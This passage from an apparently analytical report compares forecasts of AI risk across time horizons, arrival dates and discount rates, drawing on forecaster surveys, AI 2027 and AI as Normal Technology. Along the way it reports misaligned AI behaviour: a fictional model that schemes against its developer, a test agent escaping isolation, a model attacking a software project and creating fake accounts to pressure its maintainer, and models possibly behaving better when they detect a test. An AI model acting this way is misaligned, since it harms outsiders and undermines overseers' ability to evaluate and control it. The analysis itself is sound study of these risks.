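The two sides moved only slightly during the project. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

The thousand-year question came from a survey, suggested by one participant, that covered six outcomes. Three were forms of extinction: people using AI to cause it, AI causing it intentionally, and AI causing it by accident. Another was a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level. In the remaining two, most people were alive but miserable, with well-being in the median country below 4 out of 10, either because people misused AI (to run a global surveillance state, for example) or because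 AI had this effect without anyone directing it. The median country in 2020–2022, Bolivia, scored about 5.7.

The survey also asked about these six outcomes before 2100, which makes it possible to change one thing at a time:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Any of the six outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
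| Any of the six outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Widening the set of outcomes divides the ratio between the groups' forecasts by about 36, and extending the horizon then divides it by about 3.5. By this measure, the wider definition narrowed the gap far more than the longer horizon did. In percentage points, however, the wider definition pushed the groups further apart, and only the longer horizon brought them closer.

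The ratio is usually the better guide for ranking risks because expected harm is proportional to probability. A 167-fold disagreement could move AI from the bottom of a list to the top, while a 1.3-fold disagreement would seldom move it more than a place or two.

Even so, the choice of horizon might account for more than a factor of 3.5 in the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues measured its effect only for the wider set of outcomes, and did not ask for the chance of an existential catastrophe, as they had defined it, over a thousand years. If the sceptics think extinction becomes much more plausible after 2100, a longer horizon could have closed much of the gap on that question too.

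*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. That is fair, but for the sceptics "catastrophe" mostly means outcomes other than extinction, at least in this century. Their medians for the three forms of extinction by 2100 add up to about 0.06%, but they gave 4% to misery caused by misuse, 2.5% to misery that nobody intended, and 1% to a population collapse.

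The concerned group ranked the outcomes differently. Their highest figure was 12%, for AI intentionally causing extinction, and they gave misery caused by misuse 2%, half the sceptics' figure. Both groups were forecasting over the same period, so the choice of horizon cannot explain why their rankings differed. The survey also does not show whether the sceptics' ranking changes after 2100, because forecasters estimated the six outcomes only as a group for those years.

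### The same total, in different centuries

The groups nearly agree about the danger over a thousand years but disagree sharply about when it comes. The table gives each group's median for three periods. The hazard rates in brackets are calculated from those medians as if they were one person's forecast and the risk were spread evenly within each period.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
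| Before 2100 | 35% (0.56% a year) | 7.6% (0.10% a year) |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% (0.05% a year) | 12% (0.14% a year) |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% (0.002% a year) | 20% (0.035% a year) |

The concerned group sees this century as the dangerous one. Its members presumably think that if people survive the arrival of very powerful AI, they will have learned to live with it, and hardly any risk will remain. The sceptics expect the risk to be highest in the next century and to continue, at a lower rate, for hundreds of years after that. The concerned group's hazard rate is more than five times the sceptics' before 2100, but only about a third of the sceptics' in the following century.

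The sceptics' figure of 30% comes from a separate question, on which their median chance of escaping all six outcomes was 70%. Adding their medians for the three periods instead gives almost 40%, the same as for the concerned group. But at least three-quarters of the concerned group put the thousand-year risk above 30%, so the groups had not fully converged. The ratio of 1.3 is best read as showing that the two groups' estimates were roughly the same.

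Forecasts also converge somewhat over long periods through arithmetic alone. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a hazard rate of 1% a year and another gives it 0.1%. Over ten years, their forecasts are about 10% and 1%. Over a thousand years, they are nearly 100% and 63%, although the forecasters still disagree tenfold about the risk in each year. A small ratio between long-term forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters agree about how the danger works.

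The agreement also depends on giving distant centuries close to full weight. Suppose a planner treats all six outcomes as equally bad, places each harm in the middle of its period and discounts at 3% a year. The concerned group's total then falls to about 11% and the sceptics' to just under 3%, a ratio of about 4, which is close to the ratio with a cut-off in 2100. Under ordinary discounting, the two groups would therefore recommend quite different budgets for AI safety.

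### Powerful AI and dominant AI

Both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century, so doubt about its arrival does not explain the sceptics' later dates. The sceptics' median probability of "powerful AI" by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists.

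The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last 5% of tasks might include many of the most important ones, much as self-driving cars handled ordinary roads long before they could handle every situation. Controlling the physical world takes robots, which they expected to improve more slowly than software. Some thought AI might run out of useful training data. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people develop powerful AI by 2100 but do not deploy it widely, perhaps because it costs too much or because governments agree to hold it back.

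One sceptic said they would see the risk very differently if the question were about any of the three centuries after this one, so the horizon was a large part of the disagreement for this person. Many published disputes about AI concern the arrival date, but in this study the delay between arrival and dominance seems to have mattered more. The arrival date may still have played some part, because two groups can both expect powerful AI by 2100 and differ by decades on the year. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%.

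### Other reasons for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues identified three other important sources of disagreement about AI itself. Concerned participants thought a sufficiently advanced system would probably develop goals that it could advance by killing people, or that would lead it to use up resources people need. Sceptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no good reason to think them more likely than the many harmless alternatives. They also thought that killing every human would remain very difficult, and that society would respond to early signs of danger.

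The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%. The sceptics consider mass death far more likely than an existential catastrophe, but the groups still differ by a factor of 32.

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They listed the steps that would have to go wrong before people died out, gave each a modest probability and multiplied, which produces a small chance of extinction. Concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps that would have to go right for people to survive, which produces a small chance of survival.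 Both methods are valid if the probabilities are right, but each makes it easy to overlook how the steps depend on one another, or other routes to the same result.

Concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics wanted demonstrations. Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. If several leading alignment researchers halved their risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would cut their own from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change their estimate.

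Misunderstanding was probably not a major cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Persistent disagreement is also fairly common in adversarial collaborations like this one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) studied scholars who had taken part in them. Only about 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, while 24% reported no change and 41% called it complicated.

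### Why evidence by 2030 would close so little of the gap

The groups disagreed mainly about the longer term, so they could not just wait a few years to see who was right. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer on the risk by 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the long-term risk if it happened.

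One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

Two participants, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, illustrate the effect. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR reaches that conclusion, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30.3 points. If METR does not, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would barely move, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

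Blake and Yael also disagreed about how likely a "yes" was, and Rosenberg and colleagues combined their estimates into a single probability of about 22%. The expected difference after 2030 is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, which is only about 1 point, or 5%, less than the difference today. Rosenberg and colleagues' logarithmic measure of disagreement gives a reduction of 5.35%.

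A "no" is therefore the answer most likely to bring Blake and Yael closer, since it would reassure Yael slightly, while a "yes" would worry both of them but push them further apart. A sceptic's forecast is also unlikely to move much, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who now gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

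An uneventful 2030 would not surprise a sceptic who expects AI to become dangerous in the 22nd century, since seventy years would still remain before 2100. A dramatic 2030 might not settle the disagreement either. In September 2026, Narayan described to Parliament an incident in which an AI agent broke out of an isolated test environment. The incident involved an ability related to those in the METR question, but the question requires several abilities together, and some sceptics had already warned that a model might meet the criteria in an underwhelming way.

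Many popular topics of debate were even less useful. Faster economic growth in the United States before 2030, for instance, would not change the median forecast in either group. Ten of the 22 participants thought explosive growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Those who found it reassuring argued that people could hardly get so much useful work out of AI without being able to control it.

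### Selection, definitions and track records

Each group had 11 people, so recruiting a few different people could have changed the medians considerably. Final forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group.

A bigger problem for measuring the effect of the horizon is that the organisers picked people who disagreed about AI risk by 2100, which guaranteed a huge gap on that question. If a teacher selects the best and worst pupils on a mathematics test and then gives them a history test, the gap will probably shrink, because the teacher did not select them for history. The gap between these two groups would likewise probably have shrunk on almost any other question about AI. In the tournament, where people took part because of their expertise or forecasting record, the median AI expert's estimate of extinction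 by 2100 was only about eight times the median superforecaster's.

The definitions also made the forecasts harder to interpret. One concerned participant lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55%, largely because they had come to think that AI might take over without killing everyone. The definition made this look like a more optimistic view, which it hardly was. A sceptic raised their forecast after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed only in 2120 or 2220. The question about AI displacing humans has a different weakness, because some participants did not think displacement would necessarily be bad.

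The thousand-year survey's questions about well-being set no minimum duration, so a few miserable decades followed by a full recovery could apparently count as much as extinction. The survey therefore covers a very long period in which a disaster could happen, but provides almost no information about how long the effects would last, which matters most for comparing a temporary disaster with lock-in.

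There is also little reason to trust forecasts for the year 3000. Most research on the accuracy of this kind of forecasting covers periods of up to two years, though Rosenberg and colleagues cite some evidence of skill over 25 years on certain questions. Many participants called their long-range figures speculative. People with very little evidence may settle on middling numbers such as 30% or 40%, so the groups' agreement might reflect shared ignorance more than a shared expectation.

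The tournament's short-range forecasts now offer a partial test of the two kinds of forecaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the organisers checked 38 questions with known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

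This is some reason to think the sceptics' dates are too late. If they moved the risk they now place in the 22nd century earlier, part of their 12% would fall before 2100, and the two groups would be closer on the shorter horizon as well. But the sceptics already expected powerful AI this century. They doubted that it would soon dominate the physical world, and a mathematics medal is little evidence about that.

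The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so the experts were not simply better at predicting technology.

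More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute launched a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025 to follow experts' predictions of AI progress over time. Repeated forecasts could show whether the sceptics' date for dominant AI stays near 2450. If it keeps moving, the sceptics may have meant little more than "not for a very long time".

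## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: when the arrival date moves a risk inside the horizon

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a world in which AI surpasses people at every cognitive task by December 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, predicts that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. The main risk in *AI 2027* is misalignment, while the main risks in *AI as Normal Technology* are misuse, accidents, inequality and concentrated power. Neither argument depends on the welfare of distant generations, so the dispute shows how far the expected arrival date can change the ranking of risks when both sides care about people alive today.

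### Superintelligence by the end of 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to do AI research, so each improvement in the systems speeds up the next. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would with human researchers alone. By March 2027, the company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. This multiplier reaches ten in June and about fifty in September, when OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A shortage of chips for experiments keeps the multiplier from going higher.

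In the AI 2027 scenario, misalignment arises during training. OpenBrain rewards its models for succeeding at difficult tasks, but it can check their honesty only in a few areas, such as well-defined machine learning problems. Elsewhere, training rewards answers for looking honest. By September 2027 the company's newest model, Agent-4, has aims that conflict with OpenBrain's and is willing to scheme to achieve them. China has already stolen an earlier model, and fear of losing the race makes both the company and the White House reluctant to slow down.

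The story also includes near-term harms, such as a collapse in programmer hiring and a model that could help amateurs design a biological weapon, but these do not determine how it ends. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes the outcome as either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Such a concentration of power would be lock-in that begins within a few years.

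When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' single most likely year, but their medians were later. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a firm prediction. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they had wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and accepted that every added detail made it less likely to come true exactly as written.

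*AI 2027* did not recommend policies. The AI Futures Project did that a year later in *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries agree to ban runaway self-improvement, verify that both are complying, and use the extra decade to solve alignment.

### A technology that spreads over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its effects will arrive gradually. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

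Their main reason is that a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. In a set of slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the factory around electricity, which took decades. Law and caution slow adoption further where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

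"AI as Normal Technology" considers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment. It regards a misalignment catastrophe as speculative because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, the more important dangers are inequality, concentrated power, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation, or keeping powerful models in a few hands, partly because they see it as a cause of concentrated power. They also think it is too early for laws aimed at superhuman AI. As a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell points out, this objection does not extend to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes.

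Narayanan and Kapoor write in "AI as Normal Technology" that they see no need to imagine a world further ahead than the one they describe, because they reject the idea of a sudden jump in capabilities.

### One window, two rankings

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the arrival date. Two planners look ahead to the end of 2036 and count only harm to people alive today. Both think that misuse, accidents, inequality and concentrated power together do 3 units of damage a year, or 30 over the decade. Both also think that if AI matching the best humans arrives within that period, there is a 10% chance that misalignment causes a catastrophe of 1,000 units by the end of 2036.

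The first planner gives such AI an 80% chance of arriving by then, so misalignment scores 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 80 units, and ranks first. The second gives it a 5% chance, so misalignment scores 5 and ranks below the other harms. The order reverses at a 30% chance of arrival. The planners agree about ethics, the horizon and how dangerous the technology would be once it existed.

The real authors also disagree about that last point. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen think alignment will be essential because other ways of controlling AI will fail as it becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident in those other controls. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% rather than 10%, misalignment would score only 8 units, which would also reverse the first planner's ranking.

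The two disagreements are connected, however. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a company could build AI of this kind in a laboratory. They expect it to need a long period of real-world trial and error, which would give people time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. In their view, slow progress both postpones and reduces the risk. The forecasters whose median dates for AI becoming dominant were 2045 and 2450 disagreed about much the same step from capability to influence.

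The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply identifies the biggest disagreement as whether AI will start improving itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years. If it does, the reply argues, the resulting systems will overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on.

### What the authors agree on

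At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and found none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, coordinate and work independently at least as well as top humans. All five signatories from the two groups agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would be a normal technology until it did. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

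Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in return that things will not be normal, and that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. If strong AGI comes more gradually, they consider the endpoint to be beyond the horizon that anyone can reasonably foresee and plan for. The concession doesn't commit them to ranking misalignment first, but it makes their ranking of risks depend on when strong AGI arrives.

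The statement also shows that both groups regard misalignment as partly a present problem. They agree that nobody has solved alignment for current systems, that systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree about how much damage misalignment can do, and how soon.

### How the forecasts have moved

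At least one signatory dropped the agreement about 2029 within a year. The AI 2027 team has moved its dates several times, first later and then earlier. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates. Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
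| Around the end of 2025 | AI that replaces a company's programmers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AI that replaces a company's programmers | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces a company's AI researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change in its forecasts mainly to faster progress in programming than its forecasters had expected. They changed their forecasts again in November because METR had estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as before. From that estimate, they inferred how much AI was speeding up progress. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland and colleagues responded by calling for an industry-wide pause, or at least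 a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement.

These revisions matter to anyone using a fixed window. In November 2025, a five-year window would have included Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI but excluded Larsen's (2033) and Lifland's. Three people who wrote the same scenario could have disagreed about whether its central risk belonged on a list like the UK's National Risk Register. Even when a forecaster's median falls outside the window, almost half of their probability may still fall inside it.

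Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their dates therefore leave out any pause, including the one they recommend. The actual arrival date depends partly on policy, and a government that believed an early forecast might slow development enough to make the forecast wrong.

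Narayanan and Kapoor have made few dated predictions to revise, but they have clarified when their argument applies. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, explaining that slow adoption protects jobs but does not protect anyone from misuse. A hospital may take years to introduce an AI system, while a criminal can use one to attack the hospital immediately. This helps explain why misuse can be urgent even for people who expect AI to transform the economy slowly.

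In the July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a new research organisation that will study both the prospects for such self-improvement and the obstacles to adoption. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change, but self-improvement, which the original essay covered little, is now one of the main things they plan to watch.

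### Evidence on the pace of progress

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this to 75%, and the August update put it at 70–90%. By November they thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Other predictions have been less accurate. As of August, they saw no sign that China had merged its AI companies into a single national project, and a survey showed no increase in public attention to AI, which they counted as their largest error.

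METR's November report is the most important recent evidence for an early date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck to its continuing. However, the range is wide, and Anthropic redacted parts of the report.

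It is also hard to measure how much AI helps the people who build it. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. METR measured a gain of only 4–20% in a separate study of programmers, but thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) raises a more basic objection. He largely endorses METR's findings but argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades usually think the difficulty comes afterwards, when AI has to master fields where data are scarce and success is hard to judge, so faster research at Anthropic is not evidence against their view. He also suspects that the company's larger supply of chips for experiments explains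 some of the acceleration.

Narayanan makes a similar point about Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI now does. He observes that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet still need human engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, because some of the work between tasks can't be specified precisely and people will still have to do it.

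This evidence makes an arrival within ten years hard to dismiss, but it is much weaker evidence on whether 2027 is the right date. Even some sceptics give early dates a substantial probability. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), has a median of 2040 for full automation, which falls outside a ten-year window. Yet he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. A planner who considered only Erdil's median would ignore a one-in-five chance of such AI arriving in little more than two years.

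### Misaligned behaviour in existing systems

Some misaligned behaviour has already occurred outside fiction. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

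The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. To test whether the model had treated the target as part of an exercise, the institute told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. Attacks did not become less frequent, even though the model, when asked separately, often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

This is misalignment under the definition used here, because neither Anthropic nor the institute intended the model to attack an outsider. If the code had been accepted and caused damage, the result would have been a cyberattack, a harm that even a two-year window covers. It therefore makes little sense to call misalignment as a whole a "long-term" risk.

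The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) calls the behaviour a severe form of dishonesty, but the model had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. To cause a catastrophe, a system would also have to evade those safeguards, resist attempts to shut it down and do damage on a vastly larger scale. The test shows that a model will attack a software project, but not how likely those further steps are.

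It is also unclear whether the problem is shrinking. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may be better aligned, or they may behave better when they detect a test. The incident is a reason not to replace the 10% in the example above with a figure near zero, but a planner could reasonably choose 1% or 20%.

### Policies that are sound on any timeline

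The instability of these forecasts may not matter much for deciding what to do. In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is 100 years away, but argued that for less extreme differences the right actions are mostly the same. Whichever decade AGI arrives in, he thinks companies should assess the risks of their systems more rigorously and share what they learn about safety, governments should hire competent people and start on serious regulation, and researchers should do basic work on safety.

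He also doubts that better forecasts would help as much as people expect. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were confident that AI would become much better at generating text and images, and they were right. Knowing this in advance did not help them prepare very much, because they still had to study each system once it existed and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

The joint statement of November 2025 is good evidence for Brundage's view. Two groups whose expectations differ by decades agreed on policies that can be adopted without first settling the arrival date. They agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test models, that whistleblowers need better protection, that governments need more technical expertise, and that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

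The main reply is that a policy can be sound on any timeline and still take too long. Brundage himself acknowledges that a plan needing decades may come too late. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and power grids to use AI to find and fix their security flaws, and they want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. They admit that this requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government has a poor record on all three. A ten-year programme of this kind, started now, would finish before Erdil's median of 2040, but it would have barely begun if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027.

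The date matters most for temporary measures with major drawbacks. A pause in 2027 would delay the benefits of AI in medicine and elsewhere, and would gain little if superhuman AI were still 40 years away. If superhuman AI were one year away, a pause might be the only measure that could take effect in time. Brundage wrote that he would reconsider if someone showed him that different timelines within a reasonable range lead to substantially different policies. His example of that range was AGI arriving this century but probably not in the next few years. By late 2026, the *AI 2027* forecast had moved to one of the extremes outside that range, and the policy proposals had changed with it.

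Even so, an early date does not justify every restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limiting access to powerful models works for only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up, and that a society relying on such limits will be badly exposed when they fail. This objection would apply in 2027 as much as in 2040. Narayanan makes an exception for fully autonomous self-improvement, where he thinks people could lose their ability to oversee AI. He considers it a more important and practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses. The plan in *AI 2040* also centres on preventing runaway self-improvement, so the two sides are now closer on this policy than their dates suggest.

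## Cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive now

A pause in AI development or a large safety programme has costs, so a government has to decide how much protection is worth buying. For such decisions, economists use cost-benefit analysis, which converts a policy's expected gains and losses into money and compares them. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) and *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) apply it to catastrophes that AI might cause. Both conclude that governments should probably spend far more on prevention, even if they give no weight to people not yet born.

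If they are right, AI catastrophe can rank near the top of a government's priorities even without counting distant generations. Their conclusion depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is in the next decade or two, and on how much of that risk spending can remove. Jones also seems to have mixed up units in his headline figures, which makes the case for spending look much stronger than it is at the level of risk he assumes.

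### Where a discount rate comes from

The UK Treasury bases its discount rate on the Ramsey rule, named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = pure time preference + (income growth × how fast the value of extra income falls)

Pure time preference gives less weight to later welfare only because it is later. The rest of the formula reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. If the last term is 1, for example, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income.

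Until autumn 2026 the Treasury used 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for income growth and 1 for how quickly the value of extra income falls, which gives 2.5%. It then added 1% for catastrophic risk, bringing the total to 3.5%. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended assuming lower growth (1.5%) and a faster fall in the value of extra income (1.25), with a small deduction for the possibility of economic disasters. After comparing the result with bond yields and other evidence, they settled on 2%, plus 1% for the ordinary risks of public projects.

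Forecasters can estimate growth, but the dispute over the rate of pure time preference is partly moral. People generally prefer good things sooner, and a government that follows its citizens' preferences might do the same. Others argue that the rate should be zero because an injury hurts as much in 2150 as it does today. Freeman and Groom found little good evidence of what societies prefer and kept 0.5%. That rate alone reduces the weight given to a harm ten years away by 5%, and to a harm 200 years away by 63%. The dispute therefore hardly affects the ranking of an AI disaster expected within a decade, but it matters a great deal for lock-in.

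The growth part of the formula makes more sense for money than for lives. Richer people gain less from an extra pound, but they will pay more to avoid dying. Freeman and Groom suggest that officials could let the monetary value of health rise by about 2% a year and then discount it like everything else. At a discount rate of 3%, a death in 50 years would then count 61% as much as a death today, while a financial loss would count only 23% as much as the same loss today. An analyst who forgets to raise the value of life will rank distant deaths too low compared with distant financial losses.

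### Official rates in the United States and Britain

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations. The 2003 version requires them to use two discount rates. American Action Forum explains that 3% represents how society trades present against future consumption, and 7% is the average pre-tax return on private capital. A revision in November 2023 replaced both with a 2% rate that, according to the National Law Review, fell gradually to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s and later.

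The budget office rescinded the revised Circular A-4 in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, so the discount rates are again 3% and 7% (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). An executive order had required the change, but experts cited in EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* think the withdrawal may conflict with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act.

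The University of York (2026) reports that Britain's chancellor confirmed a cut in the discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in the autumn Budget, and that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Freeman and Groom had recommended 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. Beyond that, they wanted officials to analyse the effects on welfare directly, because small errors in the rate compound into enormous ones. HM Treasury's earlier rules had limited the calculation to 125 years since 2018, which would leave out most of a thousand-year regime.

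The table shows how much of a harm's weight remains at the three American rates.

| Years until the harm | 2% | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.000001 |

At a 7% annual discount rate, a harm 200 years away has to be about 750,000 times as large as a harm today to count equally. A harm ten years away keeps at least half its weight at any of these rates.

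In the earlier example with three invented harms, misalignment (B) still ranks first and lock-in (C) last at discount rates of 2% and 7%, as they did at 3%. But misalignment falls below near-term harms (A) if its catastrophe comes later than year 40 at 2%, year 31 at 3% or year 20 at 7%. Switching between official rates can therefore change the order of these two, but only for people who expect the catastrophe to be decades away.

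### Jones's model

The US government already puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and agencies use it to decide, for instance, whether a road safety rule is worth its cost.

Jones applies the same idea to extinction. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person each year. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones claims only that people will accept large losses to avoid a risk of that size, not that 4% was the right amount.

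In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for T years. There is then a single chance of extinction, and if it does not happen, the person enjoys the rest of their life. The best level of spending satisfies

u′(c) = −p′(x) × β × V

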